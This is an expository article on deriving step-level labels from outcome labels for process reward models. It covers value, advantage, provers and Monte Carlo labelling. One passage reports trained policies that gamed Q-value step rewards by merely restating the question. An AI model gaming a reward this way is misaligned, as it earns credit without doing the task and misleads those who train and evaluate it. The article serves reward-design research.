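# Turning Outcome Labels into Step and Token Labels, and the Errors This Introduces

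## What coarse and fine labels are, and why one does not determine the other

Developers train AI systems on labels, which are judgements of how good a piece of work is. Many labels are coarse, meaning that they judge the whole work, as when a grader marks the final answer to a mathematics problem or a reader prefers one chatbot reply to another. A coarse label that records only whether the final result is right is an outcome label. A fine label judges part of the work, such as one step of a solution, one stated reason, or one token (a word or word fragment, the unit in which a language model produces text). Outcome labels for mathematics and code cost almost nothing, because a program can compare the answer with a key or run the tests. Fine labels have traditionally needed a person to read the work, so developers have devised many procedures for turning coarse labels into fine ones.

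They use the results mostly to train oversight models, which evaluate the work of other models. An outcome reward model (ORM) gives one score to a complete answer, and a process reward model (PRM) gives a score to each step. Developers use the scores to pick the best of several answers and as rewards in reinforcement learning, where training shifts a model towards the attempts that earn more.

### One problem, two solutions

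Ana buys 4 pens at 3 euros each, pays with a 20-euro note, and then finds 5 euros in the street. How much money does she have? Her change is 8 euros, so she ends with 13. Suppose a model makes two attempts at the problem.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Outcome label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solution A | 4 × 3 = 12 | 20 − 12 = 7 | 7 + 5 = 12 | wrong |
| Solution B | 4 × 3 = 12 | 20 − 12 = 7 | 7 + 5 = 13 | right |

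Both solutions make an error at step 2. In solution A the error carries through to the answer, while in solution B a second error happens to add back the missing euro.

Suppose a developer has only the outcome labels and wants a label for step 2. The two solutions match character for character through step 2, so that step is either right in both or wrong in both. But their outcome labels are opposite, so any rule that gives step 2 a different label when the outcome differs must mislabel it in one of them. The crudest such rule copies the outcome label onto every step. It marks the correct step 1 in solution A as wrong, which is a false negative, and the incorrect steps 2 and 3 in solution B as right, which are false positives.

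Step labels don't determine the outcome label either. A marker who records where the first error occurs will write "step 2" for both solutions, and a reader can't tell from that record which one reached 13.

In a solution of T steps, the first error can be at any of the T steps, or there may be no error. A wrong answer rules out only the no-error case, which leaves T candidates for the first error (three for Ana's solution, ten for a ten-step one). If the developer wants a separate label for every step, there are 2^T possible patterns of right and wrong steps, and a wrong answer excludes only the pattern in which every step is right. For ten steps, that leaves 1,023 of 1,024 patterns. A right answer excludes no patterns if errors can cancel. With tokens instead of steps, T runs into the hundreds.

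Outcome labels still provide some evidence about individual steps. A step that repeatedly appears in failed solutions is suspect. But this inference is statistical, so it requires many solutions, and it depends on assumptions about how the model continues after the step.

Step 3 of solution A raises a different difficulty. Correctness, in the sense used here, means that a step is true and follows from what precedes it, whoever continues from there. The sum 7 + 5 = 12 does follow from step 2, but Ana does not have 12 euros. Whether the step is correct depends on which half of the definition one leans on, and labelling schemes have settled the matter by convention. (Some derived labels do not record correctness at all. They record value, the chance that a given model reaches the right result from this point, or advantage, the change in that chance.)

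### Why overseers want fine labels, and why they derive them

A developer who sees a wrong answer learns that something failed, but not what. Credit assignment is the problem of working out which part of the work caused the success or failure. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) argue in *Let's Verify Step by Step* that this problem is worst on hard questions, because most of the solutions a model writes for them contain an error somewhere, so one more "wrong" label adds little information. Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, describe the extreme case in reinforcement learning, where some common methods reward each attempt relative to the other attempts at the same problem. If every attempt fails, the rewards are identical and the model learns nothing from those attempts.

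Fine labels also let an overseer withhold reward from right answers reached through flawed reasoning, which are not rare. In *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had experts check right-answer solutions from open models of that period. The experts found a wrong step in 3.5% of those solutions on GSM8K (grade-school word problems), 18.8% on MATH (competition problems), and 32.2% and 51.8% on two harder sets, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. *FAPO* (2025) reports flawed reasoning in 20% to 40% of right-answer solutions across several later models, though the judge was another language model, Qwen3-32B.

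Real lucky answers are often messier than solution B. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) includes one about a class with 30 boys, three times as many girls as boys, and a tenth as many nongendered children as boys. The model divides 30 by 10, writes that there are 3 boys, and repeats this for several lines. It then multiplies 3 by 30 to get 90 girls, adds 90, 30 and 3, and gets the correct total, 123. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) sorts such solutions from one small model into six types. In the "miracle steps" of the title, the model reaches a crucial result by a route that the human reviewers could not follow.

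People can supply fine labels, but their work is expensive and they don't always agree. Uesato and colleagues tested 91 candidate annotators and accepted 21. They later threw out the work of four who agreed poorly with the others, and finished with 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions. Zheng and colleagues recruited annotators with doctoral-level mathematics and still discarded about 30% of their cases, because no three annotators agreed, even with as many as five labelling a case. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, expect the cost of human evaluation to rise as reasoning grows longer, while automatic checkers can grade large numbers of attempts without anyone reading them. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, say the expense of human labelling pushes researchers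 towards automatic step labels.

### Human step labels against outcome labels

Two early studies tried to measure the benefit of supervising steps. In one, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind trained versions of a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K. They trained one version to imitate human-written solutions line by line, and another with reinforcement learning based only on the final answer. Each version then wrote 96 solutions per test problem and answered by majority vote.

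The imitation model got 22.3% of final answers wrong, and the outcome-trained model got 23.5% wrong. Their reasoning differed more. Among solutions with a right answer, human raters found at least one wrong step in 11.4% of the imitation model's solutions and 19.8% of the outcome-trained model's. These figures are noisy. They fall to 4.8% and 7.9% if an error counts only when both raters found it, and rise to 18.0% and 31.7% if one rater's objection is enough.

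That experiment compares imitation with reward, so it does not isolate the effect of labels. The same study tests labels more directly by using an ORM and a PRM to choose among the imitation model's 96 solutions. For the PRM, annotators marked the first major mistake in each solution, and the team counted every step from there on as wrong. When the ORM chose, 14.8% of final answers were wrong, and 4.4% of the solutions with correct answers had a flawed step. When the PRM chose, the figures were 14.1% and 3.5%. These results are close, and the comparison is confounded because the team had so few human labels that it initialized the PRM from the trained ORM.

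The most surprising result is that the ORM, trained only on outcome labels, made step-by-step predictions that agreed with the human step labels more often (85%) than with the outcome labels (77%). Uesato and colleagues suspect that the model finds it easier to recognise a sound step than to work out the answer. They also warn against generalising from this result, since wrong steps in mathematics seldom lead to right answers. That assumption seems fair for grade-school problems, where the ProcessBench experts later found wrong steps in 3.5% of right-answer solutions on the same dataset, but it is much less safe for olympiad problems.

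Human raters are least reliable on solutions that may have reached the right answer by luck, which is also where the outcome label doesn't help. On the training solutions, which came from problems the model tended to get wrong, raters who passed the screening agreed on the first wrong step 92% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance and runs from 0 at chance level to 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.915. When raters judged whether a solution with a right answer was sound throughout, they still agreed 87% of the time, but kappa dropped to 0.34.

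Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI ran a larger comparison on the harder MATH problems, using models built from GPT-4. One fixed generator wrote all the solutions. The reward model picked one solution per problem, and a program graded that solution by its final answer. To rank whole solutions with a PRM, the team multiplied the PRM's step scores, which estimates the chance that every step is correct. If a PRM gave Ana's three steps 0.98, 0.10 and 0.50, her solution would score 0.98 × 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.049.

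The PRM selected a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 test problems when choosing among 1,860 solutions per problem. The ORM did only slightly better than majority voting, and the PRM's lead grew with the number of solutions. On new questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions per question, the PRM scored 72.9%, the ORM 63.8% and majority voting 61.3%.

However, the two reward models were trained on different solutions. The ORM's training set was about ten times larger, and the team had chosen the PRM's solutions for their difficulty. So Lightman and colleagues ran a second experiment on much smaller models, using the large PRM in place of human labellers. The large PRM labelled each step in one set of solutions, and also labelled each solution as a whole, marking it correct only if it judged every step correct. A third set of labels came from checking final answers.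 Step labels gave the best results at every dataset size. Of the two kinds of whole-solution label, the large PRM's gave better results than those from checking final answers.

Lightman and colleagues attribute that last gap to false positives in answer checking, which are solutions that pass because they reach the right answer, though by wrong reasoning. They add that MATH arguably exaggerates the problem, so they treat the large PRM's verdicts as the fairer outcome baseline. Part of the apparent advantage of step labels over answer checking therefore comes from mislabelled whole solutions, and it would shrink in a domain with fewer such false positives. But step labels also beat the PRM's own verdicts, which came from the same judgements with the error's location removed, so knowing the location seems to help by itself. Success was still measured by the final answer, so a reward model was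 not penalised for picking solution B.

The near-tie in the earlier study does not necessarily contradict this. Lightman and colleagues attribute the near-tie to scale. In their data, too, a small amount of step supervision does about as well as a large amount of outcome supervision, and step supervision does better than outcome supervision as the number of step labels grows.

### PRM800K

The step labels from the OpenAI study became PRM800K, a public dataset that researchers still use in 2026. After filtering, it holds about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. Labellers saw the correct final answer but no model solution. They marked a step negative if it was incorrect or unreasonable, neutral if it was correct and easy to verify, and positive if it also made progress. A positive label therefore indicates progress as well as correctness, but Lightman and colleagues counted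 neutral steps as positive, which removes most of the difference.

Two choices shaped what a PRM can learn from the data. The team mostly sent labellers solutions that had a wrong final answer but a high score from the current PRM, since the PRM had to be mistaken about at least one step in each. Only 14.2% of the labelled solutions end in a right answer, so cases like solution B are likely to be scarce. For about 95% of the labels, labellers stopped working on a solution at its first negative step, so solutions A and B would both enter the dataset as "positive, negative", with step 3 left blank.

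Stopping there saves money and avoids the question about step 3 of solution A, but it suits newer models less well because they often correct their own mistakes. Take a third attempt at Ana's problem: "20 − 12 = 7; no, that is 8; 8 + 5 = 13." Labelling would end at the 7, although the solution corrects the error and validly reaches its answer. Gan and colleagues criticise the dataset for this reason and train a PRM that estimates, for each step, the chance that it breaks a valid solution and the chance that it repairs a broken one. In *GPRM*, Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) further argue that some steps which look like errors are detours that later reasoning justifies, so a judge should read the rest of the solution before assessing them.

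### ProcessBench and its F1 score

ProcessBench tests whether a model can find the first error in a solution. It has 3,400 solutions, written by twelve open models, to problems from GSM8K, MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. The model being tested must identify the earliest wrong step or say that there is none. Zheng and colleagues ask only for the earliest error because people can disagree about whether later steps are correct, as with step 3 of solution A.

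The score combines two accuracies. Let *a* be the share of flawed solutions in which the model names exactly the right step, and *b* the share of sound solutions that it passes as sound. F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2ab / (a + b)

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers. A model that passes every solution has *b* = 100% and *a* = 0, so it scores 0. *GPRM* (Zhang et al.) reports that the general model Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct passed 96.3% of the sound solutions on Omni-MATH but located the error in only 19.0% of the flawed ones. The ordinary average of these figures is 57.7, while the F1 is 31.7.

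A solution with flawed reasoning counts as flawed even if its final answer is right, so the test checks whether a PRM evaluates the reasoning or only predicts the outcome. Of the 759 flawed Omni-MATH solutions, 259 have a right final answer, and a PRM that tracked only the answer would mark all 259 as correct.

In 2024, Zheng and colleagues trained a PRM on PRM800K that averaged 56.5 over the four sets. The best of the other open PRMs they tried reached 42.1. They also tested OpenAI's o1-mini, a general reasoning model that they only prompted to find the error, and it scored 87.9. The 14-billion-parameter PRM in *GPRM* reached 75.8 in November 2026.

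The work described so far is all in mathematics. *LSR-Ben* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) set the same task with 3,595 solutions to science and logic problems, and existing PRMs were much weaker on these. The PRMs tended to miss errors, while general language models tended to report errors that were not there.

ProcessBench scores also indicate how much outcome labels reveal about steps. Gan and colleagues' PRM scored 56.2 when trained on outcome labels alone, 58.3 when trained on human step labels alone (a fifth of PRM800K), and 65.8 when trained on both. Outcome labels evidently carry a good deal of information about where errors lie, including some that this many step labels do not supply. However, a language-model judge had already filtered these outcome labels, so they included fewer cases where the answer and the reasoning disagreed than a bare answer check would have left.

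## Correctness, value and advantage: three things a step label can mean

ProcessBench tests whether a PRM can find a wrong step, so its labels record correctness. Many of the PRMs tested on it were trained on labels that record value or advantage instead. A plain arithmetic slip usually looks bad on all three measures, but the measures can differ on other steps, and a developer who reads one kind of label as another will mislabel those steps.

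### Definitions and a worked example

In a solution with steps 1 to T, the correctness of step t is 1 if the step is true and follows from the problem and the earlier steps, and 0 otherwise. It does not depend on who or what continues the solution from there.

Value depends on a model. Let μ be any model that can continue a partial solution. Then

V_μ(t) = the probability that μ, continuing after step t, reaches the right final answer.

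V_μ(0) is μ's chance of success from the bare problem. V_μ(T) is the outcome label itself, 1 or 0, because nothing remains to write. The advantage of a step is the change it makes:

A_μ(t) = V_μ(t) − V_μ(t − 1).

Developers estimate these probabilities by sampling continuations and counting the successes. In reinforcement-learning papers, a "policy" is a model treated as a rule for choosing the next step, and a step's "Q-value" is the value after that step.

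Suppose μ solves Ana's problem three times in four from the start. Solution A ran 12, 7, 12, and solution B ran 12, 7, 13, the right answer. Plausible values are:

| | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value, solution A | 0.75 | 0.875 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Advantage, solution A | | +0.125 | −0.625 | −0.25 |
| Value, solution B | 0.75 | 0.875 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Advantage, solution B | | +0.125 | −0.625 | +0.75 |

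Step 1 raises the value a little because μ can no longer get the multiplication wrong. After "20 − 12 = 7", the value falls to 0.25 rather than 0 because μ sometimes corrects the error. The value drops most at the real error. Step 2 also gets the same label in both solutions, whereas copying the outcome label onto each step would give it different labels. But the highest-scoring step in the two solutions is the false sum 7 + 5 = 13.

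The advantages in a solution always add up to the same thing. Each intermediate value appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so the sum telescopes:

A_μ(1) + A_μ(2) + … + A_μ(T) = V_μ(T) − V_μ(0) = outcome − starting value.

The advantages in solution A sum to 0.125 − 0.625 − 0.25 = −0.75, which is the outcome, 0, minus the starting value, 0.75. In solution B they sum to 1 − 0.75 = +0.25. The outcome and the starting value therefore determine the total, and the choice of μ determines how it is divided among the steps.

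### Where the labels disagree

Three cases pull the notions apart. The numbers are invented, but the situations are ordinary.

| Step | Correctness | Value before and after | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked for the sum of 1 to 1,000, the model starts adding one number at a time | right | 0.90, then 0.10 | −0.80 |
| "20 − 12 = 7", continued by a strong model that rechecks its work | wrong | 0.99, then 0.97 | −0.02 |
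| A sound first step on a problem that μ never solves | right | 0, then 0 | 0 |

In the first case, every addition is correct, but μ will probably skip or repeat a number, or run out of tokens, long before it reaches 1,000. The step is valid but has low value, so a developer who treats low value as a sign of error will label it wrong (a false negative).

In the second case, the error barely lowers the step's value because the strong model repairs it. Labeling the step correct because its value is high gives a false positive. The same step would have had a low value under a weaker μ, so the label depends on which model continues from the step.

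In the third case, μ fails whatever the step is, so every step has a value of 0 and an advantage of 0. Neither label can distinguish good steps from bad ones on problems μ can't solve, and a value of 0 also makes sound steps look wrong.

Zhang and colleagues at Alibaba's Qwen team make the same distinction between PRMs, which should judge the current step, and value models, which predict what comes later. In their view, a developer who trains a PRM on estimated values is building part of a value model. Whether that is a mistake depends on what the labels are for. An overseer who wants to withhold reward from solution B needs labels for correctness, but someone who only wants more correct final answers may do better with labels that track progress towards them.

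### Measuring progress under a separate prover

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) argue in *Rewarding Progress* that step rewards should serve final-answer accuracy. Correctness is an uncertain guide to that, they say, because a model may have to write trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps on the way to an answer. They propose rewarding each step for progress, which they measure as the step's advantage under a second model. They call this second model the prover, and the model they want to improve the base policy.

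Their objection to raw values comes from beam search, which keeps a few partial solutions, samples several next steps for each, and retains the highest-scoring results. In their example, one candidate step lowers its solution's chance of success by 0.05, while another raises its solution's chance by 0.20. A search that ranks by value keeps the first step because its solution started from a better position, and the value reflects the quality of everything before the step as well as the step itself.

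The need for a separate prover takes a little algebra. Write π for the base policy. Ordinary reinforcement learning strengthens a step in proportion to V_π(t), the value after it. Setlur and colleagues add the prover's advantage with a weight α, so that the effective reward is

V_π(t) + α · A_μ(t).

If the prover is the base policy itself, this equals (1 + α)V_π(t) − αV_π(t − 1). The last term is the same for every step the model could have written at that point, so it doesn't affect how those steps compare. The first term gives the outcome-only update, multiplied by 1 + α.

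A very strong prover doesn't help either, because it succeeds after any step, including one that merely restates the question, so its advantages are close to zero. A very weak prover's advantages are also close to zero, because it fails after any step. The useful provers lie in between. Setlur and colleagues prove a lower bound on how much one update improves the base policy. The bound rises when the prover's advantages differ widely among the steps that the base policy tends to write, and falls when they conflict with the base policy's own advantages. A prover weaker than the base policy can have advantages that differ widely without conflicting with the base policy's.

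You can conveniently get a suitable prover by giving the base policy K attempts and keeping the best one. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the selection is perfect, the prover succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. Suppose the base policy's chance of success is 0.1 after a bad step and 0.3 after a good one, a gap of 0.2. With four attempts, the chances rise to 0.34 and 0.76, and the gap roughly doubles to 0.42. With 32 attempts, they rise to 0.97 and almost 1, and the gap shrinks to about 0.03.

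The experiments fit this account. Setlur and colleagues fine-tuned Google's Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters on MATH, and trained verifiers to predict the prover's advantages. With the same amount of computation, beam search with these verifiers was more than 8% more accurate than sampling whole answers and picking the one an ORM scored highest. For the 2B model, a prover given four attempts worked better than one given two or 32. The 27B model improved more with the 9B model as prover than with itself as prover. In reinforcement learning, adding the prover's advantages raised test accuracy by about 7% over outcome rewards alone and reached a given accuracy with about a sixth of the samples. The 2B model was the best prover for both the 2B and the 9B base policies.

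All of these figures count right final answers, so they are evidence for rewarding progress when the goal is right answers. They don't measure whether the highly rewarded steps were correct. Setlur and colleagues also leave open how to choose a prover automatically as the base policy improves.

That last difficulty has occurred in practice. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) tested their own implementation of the method, since no official code was available, on a path-finding puzzle that their 1.5-billion-parameter model never solved. With a prover that never solved it either, every advantage was zero, as in the third case above. They then tried provers built from models that solved about 65% and 85% of the puzzles. These gave non-zero advantages roughly half the time or a little more, but the base model still solved nothing, and its answers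 often degenerated into repeated characters. Prakash and Buvanesh suspect that the provers were too unlike the base model. The method did work on an easier puzzle that the model already solved about 20% of the time, but so did plain outcome rewards. When easier puzzles were added to the training set, the model eventually learned to solve the hard one with outcome rewards alone.

Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, tested step advantages estimated from the model's own continuations, the choice Setlur and colleagues had argued against. They added these advantages to GRPO, one of the methods mentioned earlier that compare attempts at the same problem. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model, this beat outcome-only GRPO by 1.5 points after the same number of updates, but the continuations consumed 91% of all generated tokens. With equal tokens, outcome-only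 GRPO made 584 updates, compared with 50 for the version with step advantages, and finished 14.3 points ahead. With equal training time, it led by 7.8 points.

A small gain per update is about what the algebra allows, since a model's own advantages can reduce the noise in its updates but cannot change their average direction. The experiment does not settle whether a separate prover is worth the extra compute. Setlur and colleagues also spread the compute differently, by sampling continuations once to train a verifier and then reusing it.

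*Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) applies a progress bonus to each episode of a long reasoning trace, roughly one attempt at the problem, rather than to the steps within an attempt.

### Any model's advantages preserve the best policy

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that if a developer uses the advantages of any policy μ as step rewards, the policy that earns the most step reward is also the best policy under the original reward (Theorem 6). This seems at first to contradict Setlur and colleagues, whose method needs a carefully chosen prover.

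The proof is the telescoping sum, averaged over many solutions. Let J(π) be the average total reward of policy π. The total advantage of π, measured under μ, averages J(π) − J(μ). Since J(μ) does not depend on π, ranking policies by average total advantage is the same as ranking them by J. Ng, Harada and Russell used the same cancellation in 1999 to prove that adding to the reward the change in any function of the current state leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) restates this theorem. When advantages are estimated, the result of Jia and colleagues holds approximately. The possible loss grows with the estimation error, the length of the solution, and how poorly the estimates cover the steps that matter.

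The two papers are compatible because they address different questions. Theorem 6 identifies the best policy but doesn't cover how quickly training finds it. A perfect prover has value 1 after every step except a wrong final answer, so its advantages are all zero until the last step, which gets 0 if the answer is correct and −1 if it is wrong. A hopeless prover also gives zeros until the last step, which gets +1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Both provers satisfy the theorem, but they only assign the outcome label to the last step.

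The theorem also doesn't directly cover the method, because its guarantee is about totals and Setlur and colleagues credit each step with only its own advantage. This choice lets the prover affect learning. If each step also got credit for all later advantages, as is usual in reinforcement learning, the advantages would telescope and the prover would drop out of the update.

Q-values lack the property in Theorem 6. Jia and colleagues show this with a two-move problem. The first move, left or right, earns nothing. After going left, a careful second move earns 1 and a careless one earns 0. After going right, a careful second move earns 2/3 and a careless one earns 1/2. The best policy goes left and then makes the careful move, for a total of 1. The reference policy μ also goes left, but its second move is always careless.

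| Route, with a careful second move | True reward | Sum of μ's Q-values | Sum of μ's advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| Right | 0 + 2/3 = 2/3 | 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6 | 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 |

Going left has a Q-value of 0, because μ would then be careless and earn nothing. Going right has a Q-value of 1/2, because even a careless μ earns that much there. A learner that maximises the sum of Q-values therefore goes right and ends with 2/3, a loss of 1/3. The sum counts the 1/2 twice, first as a forecast and then as part of the reward. Advantages subtract the amount already included in the forecast, and here they reproduce the true totals exactly.

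Setlur and colleagues saw this in practice when they used the Q-values of strong provers as rewards and got policies that only rephrased the question. Each restatement leaves a strong prover's chance of success high, so it earns close to the maximum reward every time. The counterexample applies to adding up Q-values as rewards, not to value labels in general. Ranking several next steps from the same partial solution by value or by advantage gives the same order, because the two differ by a constant.

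### Learning step rewards from totals

Theorem 6 applies when a developer can sample continuations. The main result of Jia and colleagues, Theorem 1, is for the case where the developer has only a fixed set of finished solutions, each with a total reward. They show that learning a good policy from such data is no harder statistically than learning from step rewards, up to factors polynomial in the number of steps.

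The conversion is a least-squares regression. The developer picks a class of candidate functions that score single steps, and selects the one whose step scores, added up over each solution, come closest to the recorded total. In symbols, r̂ minimises the sum over all solutions of

(r(step 1) + … + r(step H) − R)²,

where H is the number of steps and R the recorded total. The developer then uses r̂ to fill in the missing step rewards on fresh solutions and runs any algorithm that expects them.

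The guarantee concerns how well r̂ predicts the performance of a new policy π. With high probability, the gap between π's predicted and true average reward is at most of the order of

H^(3/2) · √(C · log(|𝓡|/δ) / n).

Here n is the number of solutions, |𝓡| is the number of candidate functions, δ is the allowed chance of failure, and C measures coverage. If solutions become twice as long and C stays the same, the bound requires eight times as much data to keep the error constant.

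Coverage, C, is the largest ratio, across all states and steps, of how often the new policy takes a step in a given state to how often the policy that produced the data does. Suppose a task has ten steps with two options each, the old policy chooses at random, and the new one always takes the first option. If the state records only the number of the current step, the new policy takes each step at most twice as often as the old one, so C = 2. Trajectory coverage, which compares whole solutions, is 1,024, because the new policy always writes a sequence that the old one produces on average once in 1,024 tries. Earlier analyses of learning from totals tended to depend on trajectory coverage, while the analysis by Jia and colleagues depends on C instead.

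This result is surprising because errors in r̂ could cancel within a solution, with one step scored too high and another too low. The proof limits how much they can cancel. Consider a state that the old policy reaches often, by many routes. What happens after the state doesn't depend on the route, so the data contain many combinations of beginnings and endings. If r̂'s error varied a lot among the beginnings, the errors in the endings couldn't cancel it in every combination, and some totals would be wrong. The error up to a common state must therefore be nearly the same for every route, and the error after it nearly the same for every ending. States where this fails must be rare under the old policy, and the new policy can visit them at most C times as often. Applying the argument step by step shows that the total error is also small under the new policy.

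Jia and colleagues extend the result to preferences, where the label records only which of two solutions is better. The bound then has an additional factor that grows exponentially with the range of the rewards, which they attribute to the standard preference model rather than to their proof. They conclude that any observed advantage of step supervision probably comes from the algorithms in use, not from a lack of information in outcome data.

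### What the guarantees do not cover

"Nearly constant" is a weaker condition than "nearly zero", which matters to anyone who wants the step labels themselves. In the regression on Ana's two solutions, the scores in solution A must add up to 0 and those in solution B to 1. The first two steps are identical, so the regression determines only that 7 + 5 = 13 must score one point more than 7 + 5 = 12. It leaves the score of step 2, where the error is, undetermined.

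More data would not remove the ambiguity. One scoring function gives 0 to every step but the last, which gets the outcome. Another gives each step its advantage under some μ and adds the starting value to the last step, so the steps of solution A score 0.125, −0.625 and 0.5. Both functions match every total exactly, as does the second with any other μ. They all rank policies identically, which is all that Theorem 1 requires to guarantee good policies. But they assign the fault to different steps, so the theorem does not guarantee correct step labels.

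It also assumes that the true reward is a sum over steps and that the candidate class contains it. For final-answer labels, a developer can satisfy the first assumption by putting the whole reward on the last step, but the reward that the regression recovers then contains no information about earlier steps. A valid argument needs every step to be right, so its correctness is a product over steps rather than a sum. *The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) gives the example of a 100-step chain with 99% accuracy per step. On average 99 steps are correct, but the chance that all 100 are correct is 0.99^100, or about 37%.

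The coverage condition raises the most serious doubt about applying the theorem to language models. A language model chooses each token based on all the text so far, so the natural state is that whole text. Different routes then never reach the same state, and the last state contains the entire solution. In the ten-step example, C rises from 2 to 1,024. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this problem for token-level training and point to robotics as a setting where their bound is more useful. A similar benefit for reasoning would require grouping texts that mean the same thing in different words, and showing that the grouping loses nothing relevant.

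The regression result applies to data already collected. The team that proved it, with one more coauthor, then studied learners that gather their own data in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025). They found near-equivalence between outcome and step rewards under a related coverage condition. But they also constructed two-step problems, with rewards that depend on d parameters, where the number of attempts needed grows roughly as d² with step rewards and exponentially in d with outcome rewards. They also show that fitting the step rewards first and exploring afterwards can fail however much data the learner collects, because the learner may never visit the states that would expose errors in the fitted rewards. Their algorithm instead fits rewards and values together.

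Even a polynomial factor can mean many more labels. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) derives that learning to verify n-step chains takes about n/ln n times as many outcome labels as step labels, provided the steps are not redundant. For 20 steps that factor is 6.7, which matches the ratio measured in the paper's experiments.

The limits are stricter when the goal is to tell whether a particular step was valid. Emadi models a solution as a chain in which good and bad states lead to overlapping futures, and η < 1 is the share of the distinction between them that survives each later step. After k further steps, at most η^k of the distinction remains, so the number of outcome labels needed grows at least as fast as (1/η)^k. In one of the paper's examples, with a million outcomes, an error can be detected at most about 110 steps before the end if η is 0.9, and about 32 steps if η is 0.7. Emadi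 puts this setting outside the scope of Theorem 1 because coverage in it worsens exponentially with length. η is smaller when a model repairs its mistakes, so outcomes from a model that recovers more reliably provide less evidence that a step was wrong.

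## Labelling steps by sampling continuations

Value is a probability, so anyone with a language model and an answer key can estimate it by sampling. In a widely used method for labelling steps, usually called Monte Carlo estimation, a second model (the completer) finishes the solution many times from each point. The number of completions that reach the correct answer determines the label. Most developers who use this method train PRMs on the labels as though they showed whether each step is correct.

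### From a solution to its step labels

The developer first cuts the solution into steps, often at line breaks. For step t, the completer receives the problem and the solution up to and including that step (the prefix), and writes K rollouts, each running to a final answer. A program compares the K answers with the key. If S of them are right, the developer can record either of two labels:

soft label = S / K

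hard label = right if S ≥ 1, wrong if S = 0

In Ana's problem, where solution A ran 12, 7, 12, the completer succeeded 87.5% of the time after step 1 and 25% of the time after the false "20 − 12 = 7" in step 2. With eight rollouts per step, a typical result is seven successes after step 1 and two after step 2. The last step needs no rollouts because it already gives the final answer, which is wrong. The soft labels are then 0.875, 0.25 and 0, and the hard labels are right, right and wrong. The soft labels drop at step 2, where the error occurs, but the hard labels place the first error at step 3. This will usually happen, because the chance that at least one of eight rollouts reaches the right answer despite the error in step 2 is 1 − 0.75^8, or 90%. In solution B, whose second error restores the right answer, the hard labels will usually mark all three steps right.

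The any-success rule comes from Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, who define the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer. The rule is appealing partly because its hard labels let them train an ordinary language model to output one of two tokens after each step. These labels would match correctness exactly if the completer met two conditions, but real completers meet neither. The completer must never reach the right answer from a flawed prefix, because the step would then get a false positive. It must also reach the right answer at least once from every sound prefix, because the step would otherwise get a false negative.

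A "step" does not have to be a logical unit. In *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024) treat any run of consecutive tokens as a step and aim for about 16 steps per solution. They had noticed that many of the rule-based steps in the Math-Shepherd data were not coherent units. Arbitrary boundaries are harmless when labelling value, which is defined at every point in a text, but they make less sense when labelling correctness, because a fragment such as half an equation is neither true nor false.

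### Math-Shepherd and the search for the first error

Wang and colleagues built the first large dataset of this kind in 2023. They sampled 15 solutions per problem from each of several models trained on GSM8K and MATH, removed duplicates, and had a 7-billion-parameter completer write eight rollouts from each step. This labelled about 170,000 GSM8K solutions and 270,000 MATH solutions. At six or seven steps per solution, the labelling took about 21 to 25 million rollouts. They listed the computing cost as a limitation but considered it far lower than the cost of human labelling.

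In 2024, Luo and colleagues at Google reduced the number of rollouts needed with a method called OmegaPRM. It labels steps only up to the first error, as Lightman and colleagues had already done with human labels, and finds that error by binary search. It first tests the prefix that ends at the middle of the solution. If any rollout succeeds, the search continues in the second half, and if none does, it continues in the first half. In one illustration, rollouts succeed 25% of the time from the prefix ending at step 4 and 50% of the time from the prefix ending at step 6, so the search moves later after each test. No rollout succeeds from the prefix ending at step 7, which makes step 7 the first error. The search took three tests, whereas working forwards from the start would have taken seven. For a solution in T pieces with K rollouts per test, the number of rollouts grows with K log T rather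 than K × T. With 16 pieces and eight rollouts per test, the search needs about 32 rollouts instead of 128.

OmegaPRM also keeps the rollouts. Each one is a new solution that shares its opening with the original, so the method stores them all in a tree and runs further searches on the ones that failed. To choose among them, it gives each stored rollout a priority of

α^(1 − MC) × β^(length / L),

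plus a bonus for parts of the tree it has visited less. MC is the share of successes from the point where the rollout began, and length is counted in tokens. Luo and colleagues set α = 0.5, β = 0.9 and L = 500. A failed 500-token rollout from a prefix that succeeds seven times in eight has a priority of about 0.83, while one from a prefix that succeeds once in eight has about 0.49. The method therefore prefers failures from positions where the model usually succeeds, since these are likely to contain an avoidable mistake.

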